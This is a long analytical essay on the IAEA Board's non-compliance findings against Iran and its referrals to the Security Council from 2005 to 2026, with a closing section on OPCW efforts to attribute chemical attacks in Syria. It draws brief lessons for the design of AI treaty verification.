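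That explains why India stopped opposing the resolution, but not why it voted for a finding it considered unjustified when it could have abstained. American pressure is a plausible reason, but the case for it rests on timing and India's odd explanation, not on any record of a bargain. India's vote was not decisive, since the resolution would have passed by 21 to 1 without it. In February 2006 India also voted for the report to the Security Council, as its government told the Parliament of India, although by then Russia and China supported it too.

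### The London agreement and the February vote

Iran's foreign ministry threatened to end all of the country's voluntary measures, including its provisional use of the Additional Protocol, unless the Board amended the resolution. On 28 September the Iranian parliament voted 162 to 42 for a motion to stop applying the protocol. Iran did not carry out the threat at once. The Indian government told its parliament that nobody presented a resolution when the Board met on 24 November. Russia had offered to enrich uranium for Iran in a joint venture on Russian soil, and the other governments wanted to see whether that would work.

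That autumn ElBaradei reported that Iran had handed over a document on casting and machining enriched uranium metal into hemispheres. He did not connect the document with weapons, and his report did not lead to a referral. Findlay notes that the report, oddly, did not mention the Board's finding of non-compliance.

On 3 January 2006 Iran told the agency that it would also resume centrifuge research, and within days it removed the seals on its equipment. In response, Britain, France and Germany declared the talks at an impasse on 12 January and called for a special meeting of the Board.

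On 30 January, before that meeting, the foreign ministers of Germany and the Security Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) settled the terms in London with the European Union's foreign policy chief. *Statement Issued by U.K. Foreign Secretary Jack Straw* (Straw, 2006) sets out their agreement that the Board would report to the Council that week, but the Council would wait for ElBaradei's report to the Board's March meeting before deciding whether to act. The United States got the report to the Council that it had sought since 2003 and the Europeans had wanted only since the previous August. Russia and China kept the case with the agency for another month.

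Olli Heinonen, the IAEA's head of safeguards, updated the Board the next day. Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the update included specific evidence that the programme might have a military side. Findlay quotes a passage from it linking the document on uranium hemispheres to making nuclear weapon components. The ministers had agreed on the referral before the Board received this technical case for it, though they may well have known what the update would contain, since an IAEA team had been questioning Iranian officials in the preceding week.

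On 4 February the Board adopted GOV/2006/14 by 27 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. Ten of the Board's seats had changed hands since September, and Iran had expected the new members, who included Cuba and Syria, to be friendlier. The sponsors lost five of their 22 earlier supporters in the rotation but gained ten other votes, including Russia's and China's.

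The resolution is unusual for a referral. In its second paragraph, the Board asked ElBaradei to tell the Security Council that certain steps "are required of Iran by the Board" and to send it all the agency's reports and resolutions on the case (IAEA 2006). Most of these were steps the Board had only urged Iran to take in September. According to Findlay, the text neither uses the word "non-compliance" nor cites the relevant part of the Statute. An earlier version, the *Draft resolution on the implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement*, recalled September's finding under Article XII.C, but that wording was dropped during negotiations.

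This makes it unclear whether the Board ever made the report it had described as "required". Article XII.C calls for a report of the non-compliance itself, addressed to both the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. The second paragraph mentions only the Council and asks for a report of the steps Iran had to take. The United States had no such doubts, and its *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) traced the decision back to September's findings and described the wait since then as another chance for Iran. The form hardly mattered in practice, because ElBaradei wrote to the Council on the day of the vote. The United Nations' *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (2006) passed on his enclosures, so the Council received the September resolution along with the other documents.

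Iran carried out its threat. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol the next day, and on 12 February the agency removed the seals and cameras that Iran's basic agreement did not require. On 11 February Iran fed uranium gas into a single centrifuge, and four days later into a linked set of ten. The Council was still waiting for the March meeting, as the ministers had agreed. By the time it issued its first statement on Iran, on 29 March, inspectors could see less of the programme than they could before the referral.

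### Iran's legal objections

Within days of the finding, Iran's foreign ministry dismissed it as "purely political and without any legal foundation" in its *Statement by the Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs on IAEA Resolution* (2005). Iran argued its case more fully in a letter of 4 November 2005, which the IAEA circulated to member states as INFCIRC/661. The letter is available in French as *Communication datée du 4 novembre 2005 reçue de la mission permanente* (IAEA, 2005).

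Iran argued that ElBaradei's reports had confirmed that its peaceful activities had not been diverted to prohibited purposes, so there was no security concern and nothing for the Security Council to consider. But the Board had based its finding on Iran's failure to declare material, processing and facilities, not on diversion. Such a failure breaches a safeguards agreement whatever the material was for. An assurance about known material also does not cover material that inspectors have not found, and the Board noted that the agency still could not rule out undeclared activities in Iran.

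Iran replied to that last point that the agency could not rule out undeclared activities in most other countries either, because such a conclusion takes years and only a handful of states had received one. This is fair, and the Board's remark alone would have been weak grounds for a finding, but most of those other countries had not hidden an enrichment programme, as Iran had.

Jenkins adds that the Board has never demanded proof of a weapons programme. In the five cases where it had found non-compliance and reported it, the Board needed only evidence, or even reasonable suspicion, that a state wanted the capacity to make bombs. His argument is based on the Board's practice, so it shows what governments have been willing to accept, not necessarily what the Statute means.

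Iran's next objection was that it had already corrected the breaches. The Board had acknowledged "good progress" in the preamble, and Iran considered it contradictory to then find non-compliance. India used the same passage to argue that the finding was unjustified. The wording of Article XII.C counts against both arguments, because it has the Board call on a state to remedy any non-compliance "which it finds to have occurred". The finding is therefore about the past, and the remedy comes afterwards. Libya's case fits this reading, since the Board found Libya in non-compliance in 2004 while praising its corrections. Iran's progress was also incomplete, as important questions about the centrifuge programme remained open.

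The objection is stronger against the second finding. If the Security Council's role depends on a present danger, a state that is correcting its records is less of a danger. The sponsors could reply that two years of partial cooperation had not earned much trust for a state that had concealed its programme for so long. Reasonable governments could differ on that judgement about risk, as the twelve abstentions suggest.

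Iran's strongest complaint was about timing. The letter argued that only political motives could explain why the Board had gone back to events of 2003. The new development was the restart at Esfahan, where inspectors had reported no failures and Iran had supplied the design information four years before it had to. In Iran's view, the Board was therefore punishing it for ending a suspension it had never been obliged to begin.

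The delay also drew criticism from people who wanted a tougher response. In 2009 the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament warned that it had put the agency's credibility at risk. The commission wanted the IAEA to keep to technical criteria and leave the political consequences to the Security Council. Jenkins answers both groups of critics. In his account, nearly all Board members knowingly held back in November 2003 to support the Europeans' deal with Tehran, and that reason disappeared when Iran abandoned its side of the deal. He argues that governments instruct their representatives on both the Board and the Council, and benefit from being able to use political judgement in both places. Jenkins is defending a policy he helped carry out, but his account fits the sequence of events.

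Iran's complaint fails legally, because a breach remains a breach while the Board waits and the Statute sets no time limit for a finding. But the complaint is largely right about how the Board behaved. If the Board withholds a finding for as long as a state keeps a voluntary promise, the promise becomes close to an obligation. The same would happen if a trigger authority withheld a finding because a government had voluntarily agreed to pause its AI training. When that government resumed training, it could say, as Iran did, that the evidence against it was old and that it had only done what the treaty allowed.

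Iran's foreign ministry also accused the agency of a "double-standard". The obvious comparison was South Korea, which the Board had not found non-compliant in 2004. South Korea had a seat on the Board in September 2005 and voted to find Iran in non-compliance. Jenkins defends the different treatment, giving weight to the lack of any sign that South Korea wanted the capacity to make weapons. But he concedes that a finding against South Korea would have helped the system by setting a lower threshold. The charge of selectivity therefore has some substance, though it supports a finding against South Korea as well, rather than leniency toward Iran.

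Iran's point that the inspectors had never used the term "non-compliance" was weak, because the agency's lawyers had already advised that the term meant the same as "breach". Iran had a stronger objection that the Board had no power to make it ratify a treaty or reconsider a reactor. The Board had only urged these steps in September, but in February it called them "required" without explaining where the requirement came from. American officials planned to solve this problem through a Security Council resolution that would turn the agency's requests into legal obligations.

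### Whether "shall report" left the Board a choice

The Board's delay in reporting Iran to the Security Council suited Iran, which did not complain about it. But the delay raised the legal question of whether the Board had any discretion over reporting. Under Article XII.C, the Board "shall report" non-compliance, and New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations*, discussing later breaches, stresses that the word is "shall" and not "may". Findlay also thinks the Statute requires the Board to report once it has found non-compliance. In his view, the Board's discretion lies earlier, in deciding whether to make that finding.

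In September 2005, nobody seemed certain how the Board could control the timing of its report to the Security Council. A US State Department official called it an "open legal question" and saw no clear mechanism for the decision. Jenkins gives the simplest answer, that the Statute doesn't specify when the Board must report. In every other case, the report had followed the finding within days. With Iran, the Board deliberately delayed the report to put pressure on the government, and sent it 133 days after the finding.

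The wording of Article XII.C supports him. The Director General must "thereupon" pass the inspectors' report to the Board, and the state must remedy its non-compliance "forthwith", but the sentence about the Board's own report contains no such word. The article is best read as giving the Board a duty to report but no deadline. Even the United States, which had wanted an immediate referral, later described the deferral as something the Board had been free to grant.

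A strict deadline might not have produced a faster referral. The sponsors' first draft combined the finding with the referral, and it did not get enough support. If the Statute had required the Board to make both decisions together, the most likely result in September 2005 would have been a bare majority for both or another resolution that deplored "failures and breaches". If an AI treaty makes a halt follow automatically from a finding, its drafters should expect governments to resist the finding itself.

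## Iran from 2006 to 2026, what followed the finding and the second referral

The Security Council first made binding demands on Iran on 31 July 2006, almost six months after the Board's report. In resolution 1696, it demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research, and threatened sanctions if Iran did not comply by the end of August. Unlike the Board, which had called for much the same in February, the Council had a clear legal basis for these demands, because Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets it bind every member state.

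Iran refused, and the Council adopted five more resolutions by June 2010. Russia and China voted for all six, and the IAEA still lists them in its reports on Iran.

| Resolution | Votes (for, against, abstaining) | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14–1–0 | Demanded that Iran suspend enrichment and reprocessing |
| 1737, December 2006 | 15–0–0 | Restricted nuclear and missile trade, froze assets and created a sanctions committee |
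| 1747, March 2007 | 15–0–0 | Banned Iranian arms exports |
| 1803, March 2008 | 14–0–1 | Added travel bans and called for cargo inspections |
| 1835, September 2008 | 15–0–0 | Repeated the demands without new sanctions |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12–2–1 | Banned heavy arms sales to Iran and created a panel of experts to monitor sanctions |

Iran expanded its programme despite the resolutions. It had 164 centrifuges running in its first large cascade in April 2006 and about 19,000 installed by late 2013. It also restricted inspections further, barring 38 inspectors in January 2007 after the first sanctions. That March, days after resolution 1747, it stopped applying the stricter rule on early notice of new plants, which it had accepted in 2003. The IAEA replied that no state could drop the rule on its own. In September 2009 Iran disclosed an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow and claimed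 it had owed the agency only 180 days' notice, as it had with Natanz.

The heaviest economic pressure on Iran came from outside the UN. In 2012, the United States and the European Union restricted its oil sales and banks. The Council's resolutions gave those measures some legitimacy, but the Board's referral did not cause everything that followed.

In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, including a 3.67 per cent ceiling on uranium enrichment, and agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again. In return, the Security Council lifted its earlier sanctions in January 2016 but kept a procedure for restoring them if Iran broke the deal.

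### ElBaradei and Amano under attack

Governments on both sides had meanwhile targeted the agency's leaders. The United States opposed a third term for ElBaradei, who had told the Security Council before the Iraq war that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases were forgeries. In December 2004 the Washington Post reported that American officials had intercepted dozens of his calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for material that could help remove him. The United States found little support for replacing him and dropped its opposition in June 2005. He and the agency won the Nobel Peace Prize that October, two weeks after the Board's finding against Iran.

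In August 2006 a staff report for the US House intelligence committee claimed that Iran was enriching uranium to weapons grade at Natanz and suggested that ElBaradei had removed an inspector for doubting Iran's intentions. The IAEA replied that its inspectors had found enrichment of only 3.6 per cent, and called the claim about the inspector "outrageous and dishonest". In 2009 France and Israel accused ElBaradei of holding back evidence of weapons work. He told the Board the charge was "politically motivated and totally baseless".

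Iran accused his successor, Yukiya Amano, of bias. An American diplomatic cable from 2009, which WikiLeaks published in 2010, described him as "solidly in the U.S. court on every key strategic decision". The cable is evidence of what American diplomats thought of Amano, or of what he wanted them to think. It does not show that anything in his reports was false, but it made the accusation hard to dispel.

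Iran also accused the agency of exposing its scientists. Assassins killed several of them between 2010 and 2012. Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, had survived one such attack. In September 2012 he told the IAEA General Conference that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. Amano maintained that his work was factual and impartial. Nobody has publicly shown that the killers got names from the IAEA. Abbasi-Davani's attackers would not have needed the agency to identify him, because the Security Council had named him in its March 2007 sanctions list.

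### Whether the 2015 closure diluted the assessment

In November 2011 Amano gave the Board a detailed account of work in Iran that could be used to develop a nuclear weapon. The 2015 deal required the agency to finish investigating that work by mid-December of that year. Sanctions relief depended on whether Iran carried out the agreed steps, such as answering questions by set dates, and not on what the answers revealed.

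In his final assessment, delivered on 2 December 2015, Amano concluded that Iran had pursued a "coordinated effort" before the end of 2003 on activities relevant to a nuclear explosive device, and that some activities had continued afterwards. He found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant skills, and he had no credible indications of such work after 2009. He also reported that Iran's building works at the Parchin military site had seriously undermined the agency's ability to verify what had happened there.

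On 15 December the Board noted by consensus that Iran had completed the steps on time, and it closed its consideration of the subject without making a finding of a breach.

The Board left the facts in Amano's assessment unchanged but weakened their legal effect. In 2015 it made no compliance finding on a coordinated weapons effort, although in 2005 it had found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and experiments. The deadline had also put the staff under pressure to finish with some questions unanswered.

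There were respectable reasons for this. Safeguards agreements cover nuclear material, and it is unclear whether design studies that use no such material would breach them. The Board had already found Iran non-compliant once, and Iran had spent nine years under UN sanctions. Another finding might have lost governments the deal and the better inspections that came with it.

Iran seems to have relied on the closure later. On 1 October 2026 it sent the agency a note attacking the Board's latest resolutions. Rafael Grossi, Amano's successor, replied on 13 October that those resolutions dealt with questions about nuclear material that the agency had raised since 2020 and Iran had not resolved, not with the issues in the 2015 report. His reply appears in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a condensed Persian version of his report of 13 November. Grossi has the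 better argument, because closing a file on past weapons work does not excuse a state from accounting for uranium it never declared, even if the uranium dates from the same years.

### Undeclared sites and the finding of June 2025

The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and in February 2021 it again stopped applying the Additional Protocol. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to the 90 per cent that a bomb typically needs. Grossi told the Associated Press that the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs, but that this did not mean Iran had one (WTOP, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation*, 2026).

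The Board's new case against Iran involved much smaller amounts of material. From 2019, inspectors took swipe samples at places Iran had never declared as nuclear sites and found particles of processed uranium. The Board said in a resolution (IAEA, 2025) that Iran had repeatedly failed to explain the particles credibly, had "sanitized" locations, and had not revealed where the material or contaminated equipment was now. Iran insisted that it had declared everything.

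The Board had demanded cooperation in five earlier resolutions between June 2020 and November 2024, and Iran retaliated against some of them. It removed 27 surveillance cameras after the June 2022 resolution and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent at Fordow after the November 2022 resolution. Iranian officials presented these steps as responses to the Board, so the causal link is unusually clear.

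At the Board's request, Grossi produced a comprehensive report in May 2025. He judged that three of the undeclared locations had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work had used undeclared material. He had no credible indications that such a programme still existed. But the sponsors of a later resolution recalled in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that he could not rule out that nuclear material remained outside safeguards, or give assurance that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful.

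On 12 June 2025 the Board found that Iran's many failures since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over this material constituted non-compliance. Nineteen members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and eleven abstained. The Board had faulted Iran for concealment in 2005, whereas the new finding concerned its refusal to explain what inspectors had found. The Board again put off the report to the Security Council. The resolution's sponsors later said they had wanted to give Iran time to change course.

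The Board found Iran non-compliant on 12 June 2025, before Iranian sites were bombed that year. The resolution it adopted on 10 June 2026, whose text is in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only "recalls" that finding and attributes it to the 2025 resolution. Wire reports also give the 2025 date. *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (Davenport and Rostampour, 2026) wrongly dates the finding to June 2026 and says the Board made it because Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. This error reverses the order of events and makes it look as though the Board first condemned Iran for the consequences of being attacked.

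### What the finding did and did not cause

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, the day after the vote, and continued until 24 June. The United States struck three nuclear facilities on 22 June. Iranian officials accused Grossi of having prepared the ground, and the hardline newspaper Kayhan wrote that he should be tried and executed. Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* makes the wider charge that unfounded IAEA warnings preceded each round of attacks and helped the attackers justify them. (Al-Manar is the television channel of Hezbollah, an ally of Iran.)

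The finding probably did not cause the attack. Binyamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said on 13 June that he had ordered preparations in November 2024 and originally planned the strike for April 2025. The finding may still have made the attack easier to defend in public, and nobody outside the Israeli government can say how much it affected the final date. Grossi told American television that nobody could believe an agency report had started the conflict, and that the report contained little new. He also told CNN during the bombing that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon. Iran's foreign ministry replied that he had said so too late.

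The IAEA stopped its inspections in Iran when the attacks began, and Grossi told the Board that the attacks had led to an "inevitable suspension" of the work (IAEA, 2025). An Iranian law suspending inspectors' access came into force on 2 July, according to the *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2025), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Military action therefore ended the inspections, and Iran's decision then kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. After earlier Board resolutions, Iran had removed equipment or expanded enrichment, but it had not shut inspectors out of its enrichment plants.

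The UN sanctions returned through the 2015 deal's "snapback" mechanism. A party that complained of a serious breach could start a 30-day period, after which the old sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany triggered the mechanism on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's breaches of the deal and not the Board's finding under the IAEA Statute.

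Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions, but under the deal's snapback procedure any permanent member could veto the continued lifting of old ones. As with the OPCW's challenge inspections, the governments that opposed action had to win a vote to stop it. No veto was needed, because a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted got only 4 votes in favour, with 9 against and 2 abstentions, according to the UN's *10,001st Meeting*. A proposal for a six-month extension failed by the same margin, as the UN's *10006th Meeting (PM)* records, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

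Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, had signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections could resume, including at the damaged sites. Iran announced that it would suspend the agreement because of the sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. On 20 November the Board demanded information about the enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled the agreement the same day. Davenport's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (2025) says the Board's vote prompted the cancellation, but Iran had already said it would suspend the agreement.

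### The war of 2026 and Iran's case against the Board

On 29 January 2026 the agency warned Iran that without information and access it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material. Iran answered that attacks and continuing threats had made normal inspections legally unworkable and practically impossible. In February satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. The agency asked to check the material, and Iran refused. That month Grossi advised on verification at indirect talks between Iran and the United States in Geneva.

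The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February, and the agency stopped its inspections a second time. Britain, France and Germany said in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026) that they had taken no part, but they joined the United States in sponsoring the June resolution. In that resolution, the Board regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance over the past year, "including its failure to provide the IAEA with requested information and access". This time the Board also cited Article 19 of Iran's agreement, stating that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion.

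Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, complained that the June resolution described the situation "as being quite normal and as if nothing had happened", Newsday reported. Iran called the text "whitewashing military aggression", because inspectors had been able to visit the sites before the strikes, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*. In September, Kazem Gharibabadi, the deputy foreign minister, wrote in a post that the attackers had bombed safeguarded facilities and disrupted verification, and were now using "that very disruption as a pretext" for a resolution, according to The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’*.

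The sponsors answered that the finding predated the attacks and concerned questions Iran had left open for more than six years. They read Grossi's reports as showing that Iran's cooperation fell far short of its legal duty "even considering the extenuating circumstances it faces". They also cited his statement that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. Jennifer Locetta, an American envoy at the UN, added that "Ukraine has been a worse and more constant war zone" and that inspectors had still worked there, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

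The Board made its finding before the bombing, so it did not invent the non-compliance afterwards. But Iran's argument is a serious objection to the later resolutions, in which the Board also complained about the loss of access. One of the four sponsors of those resolutions had helped cause that loss and was still threatening new strikes. The comparison with Ukraine is also weak. Iran had reason to fear that disclosing the location of its uranium would help the United States or Israel destroy it, and inspectors in Ukraine did not face quite that problem.

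Iran's conduct does not fit its own explanation very well either. Najafi claimed in September that Iran had "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations", although it had passed a law in July 2025 to suspend cooperation. He also claimed that inspectors could visit every unaffected facility, but the sponsors accused Iran of repeatedly delaying visits to declared sites other than the Bushehr power plant. Danger can explain why inspectors could not enter a collapsed tunnel for some months, but it hardly explains why Iran gave no account of the material for over a year. Grossi told the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter, international law and the IAEA Statute, and he offered to take Iran's legitimate security concerns into account.

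### The referral of 9 September 2026

Diplomacy delayed the referral again. On 17 June 2026 Donald Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum that left the handling of the enriched uranium, including its dilution in Iran under IAEA supervision, to a final agreement. On 8 July Trump declared the memorandum over. *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi* (2026) accused the United States of violating it within three weeks.

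On 9 September the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. Support had grown a little at each vote since the previous November, though the Board's membership had also changed since the original finding.

| Board vote | For, against, abstaining | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Found non-compliance and put off the report |
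| 20 November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Demanded information on the enriched uranium |
| 10 June 2026 | 21–3–10 | Recalled the finding and regretted the lack of a remedy |
| 9 September 2026 | 23–3–8 | Reported Iran to the Security Council |

In their September statement, published by the UK government, the sponsors said that the Board had a "mandatory obligation" to report its finding, and they listed the occasions on which it had deferred doing so. The European Union likewise called the report a "procedural step" that the Statute required, according to the EEAS. But the Board had waited 454 days to take that step, more than three times as long as in 2005 and 2006, and the sponsors and the European Union had used the timing as a bargaining tool.

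The 2026 referral was in better legal form than the 2006 one. The Board asked Grossi to send its resolutions to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly "in accordance with the relevant provisions of the IAEA Statute", as quoted in Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. It also used the term "non-compliance", which it had not done in February 2006. But Russia and China supported the 2006 referral, which led to binding demands within six months. In 2026 both countries joined Iran in a statement that the decision "lacks a legal basis" and could politicise a technical matter.

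Iran condemned both the IAEA and the resolution. Its mission in Vienna had already demanded an end to "unprofessional, unobjective, semi-technical, and politically influenced reporting", according to Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). In the same article, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China would block any Western pressure at the Council.

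### What the Security Council and the November Board did

The Council met on Iran the next day, although Russia and China tried to stop it. They could not veto the meeting because the veto does not apply to procedural votes, and they lost the vote 11 to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The meeting produced no decision. Vasily Nebenzya, Russia's ambassador, said Moscow would not allow sanctions to return "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

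In the Western view, the sanctions had been back for a year. Russia and China held that the sanctions had ended for good on 18 October 2025, when the resolution endorsing the nuclear deal expired. But the snapback period had run out three weeks earlier, so their argument holds only if Britain, France and Germany had no right to trigger snapback. Iran claims they had no such right because they had broken their own commitments first, as Tehran Times' *China, Russia reject pressure on Iran as nuclear dispute returns to UNSC* reports.

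On 17 September Russia and China vetoed an American proposal to extend the panel of experts meant to monitor the sanctions. The panel had never started work. Both countries had rejected all eight candidates that the UN secretariat proposed in April, and the sanctions committee had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Britain maintained that the sanctions still bound every UN member. Russia and China had been unable to block the return of the sanctions under snapback, but they could still refuse to help enforce them.

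The Council took up the referral on 27 October. Russia disputed the legality of the meeting and China criticised American policy, as Press TV's *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) reports. Grossi suggested revisiting the Cairo agreement to settle how inspections at the damaged sites could work. By mid-November the Council still showed no sign of a new measure against Iran.

Grossi reported on 13 November that the agency could not verify the state of Iran's uranium stocks or whether Iran was still enriching. Inspectors had worked at Bushehr in September and October but had seen none of the other facilities they had asked to visit. The agency was also increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had never inspected, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). Iran had told the agency about the plant shortly before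 the June 2025 war.

When the Board met on 18 November, Grossi proposed "gradual, technical steps" to bring inspectors back. Iran, China and Russia answered in a joint statement that full inspections could resume only after the attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible assurances that neither would recur. News accounts of the session mention no new resolution on Iran.

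## Syria from 2013 to 2018 and how the OPCW came to name attackers

On 21 August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, an opposition-held area near Damascus. Western governments threatened military strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September under pressure from the United States and Russia. International teams then removed and destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of its chemical agents, as Meier recounts in *Chemical Weapons Attacks* (2018).

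The attacks continued, and evidence grew that Syria had not declared its whole programme. In April 2014 the OPCW set up a Declaration Assessment Team to address the gaps in Syria's declaration. It also set up a Fact-Finding Mission to investigate alleged attacks, on 29 April according to OPCW (2023).

The Fact-Finding Mission could determine whether a chemical had been used as a weapon, but not who had used it. Its report on an attack at Khan Shaykhun (OPCW, 2017) is typical. The mission concluded that many people had been exposed to sarin or something like it, that the release had most likely begun at a crater in a road, and that this could only be "the use of sarin, as a chemical weapon". It did not firmly conclude whether the sarin had come from a bomb or a device on the ground, although the answer would have pointed to one side in the war.

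This limit made the mission's findings easier to accept, because no government had to admit guilt to agree with them. According to The Century Foundation, rebels and government supporters both gave the inspectors samples from Khan Shaykhun, the samples gave identical results, and all sides endorsed the conclusion that sarin had been used.

### The Joint Investigative Mechanism

In August 2015 the UN Security Council created a second body, the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism, to identify, "to the greatest extent feasible", those who had carried out, organised or sponsored chemical attacks in Syria. Russia could have vetoed the mechanism but agreed to it, as Sanders-Zakre notes in *Russia Blocks Consensus at CWC Conference* (2019). The mechanism could take up a case only after the Fact-Finding Mission had determined that chemical weapons had been used or probably had been. The Council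 renewed the mandate in 2016, but only until November 2017.

A three-person panel led the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism and made its findings. The Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) describes its method. Investigators reviewed the Fact-Finding Mission's material and listed the possible accounts of what had happened, including those governments proposed. They then interviewed witnesses, commissioned laboratories and weapons experts, and tested each account. The panel required independent corroboration for every significant element of a finding. It had no judicial powers, so it could not force anyone to testify or hand over documents.

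By October 2017 the panel had blamed four attacks on the Syrian government and two on Islamic State, the jihadist group then fighting in Syria and Iraq. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, lists all six.

| Place | Date | Chemical | Party held responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmenes | 21 April 2014 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Qmenas | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
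| Sarmin | 16 March 2015 | Chlorine | Syrian government |
| Marea | 21 August 2015 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
| Umm Hawsh | September 2016 | Sulphur mustard | Islamic State |
| Khan Shaykhun | 4 April 2017 | Sarin | Syrian government |

Syria had reported the Umm Hawsh incident to the OPCW. Two women fell ill there after cleaning a house that a mortar shell had hit, and doctors found the blisters that sulphur mustard causes. Experts calculated that such shells could fly only one or two kilometres and that a second shell had come from the east or south-east, where Islamic State held positions. The only other force within range was the Syrian Democratic Forces, who held the village and would have been shelling their own position. The nearest government troops were almost nine kilometres away.

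Russia, Syria and Iran consistently called the panel's reports biased. The panel also made two findings against Islamic State, which show that it was willing to blame the Syrian government's enemies when the evidence pointed to them, though they do not prove that it was impartial.

### The case against Syria at Khan Shaykhun

In April 2017, rebel groups held Khan Shaykhun, a town in north-western Syria. A sarin attack there on 4 April killed about 100 people and injured at least 200 more. The United States struck Syria within days, more than six months before the Joint Investigative Mechanism named a culprit.

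The investigators started with eight accounts of what had happened and pursued three. One was that an aircraft had dropped a sarin bomb. Another was that the government's opponents had set off a sarin device on the ground to frame the government. The third was that an ordinary air strike had hit a store of toxic chemicals, but the investigators found nothing connecting the buildings in question with the release of sarin.

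The panel relied mostly on the crater, which was about 1.5 metres wide and half a metre deep, to decide between a bomb and a planted device. Syria argued that someone had placed a 25-litre container of sarin on the road with up to 10 kilograms of explosive. Three institutes and two independent experts studied photographs and videos of the crater for the panel. They thought such a charge would have done far more damage to the surroundings. A metal cabinet a few metres away had no significant holes, and a large piece of metal was too deep in the road for such a charge to have buried it. They thought a heavy object had most likely hit the road at high speed, probably a liquid-filled bomb with a small explosive charge.

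Chemical evidence linked the sarin to Syria's old stockpile. The OPCW had taken samples of a sarin ingredient known as DF when it removed that stockpile in 2014. Manufacturing leaves impurities that can reveal how a chemical was made. All five samples of Syrian DF contained phosphorus hexafluoride, which forms when DF is made with hydrogen fluoride, a dangerous gas that is difficult to handle outside a chemical plant. The samples from Khan Shaykhun contained it too, along with two other types of impurity that appeared when chemists made sarin from Syrian DF in the laboratory. The panel concluded that the DF used to make the sarin very likely came from Syria, but added that this did not show who had released the sarin.

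The evidence about aircraft was weaker. Two witnesses had filmed plumes over the town between 6.42 and 6.52 that morning, and an aircraft could be heard in the footage. Syrian records showed government jets flying at about that time, and a pilot said he had come within 7 to 9 kilometres of the town. A map released by the United States showed an aircraft flying over the town, but another map showed an aircraft coming no closer than about 5 kilometres. A weapons expert advised that a bomb released at those distances could have reached Khan Shaykhun, depending on the aircraft's height, speed and path. The government announced in April that it had bombed the town around midday, but later told investigators that it had not attacked the town at all. The investigators found no specific information to confirm or rule out that a jet from the suspected base had bombed Khan Shaykhun.

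The panel said it was "confident" that Syria was responsible. It inferred this from the crater, chemical evidence and the presence of Syrian aircraft nearby, and had no direct evidence of the bomb being dropped.

### Russia's technical objections

Russia responded on 31 October 2017 with a letter to the UN, cited here in its Chinese version, Nebenzia's *2017年10月31日俄罗斯联邦常驻联合国代表给秘书长的信* (2017). In it, Russia accused the investigators of refusing to visit the site, neglecting the chain of custody (the record of who has handled a piece of evidence) and failing to use available methods. It also accused them of trusting unidentified witnesses who might not have been in the town that morning.

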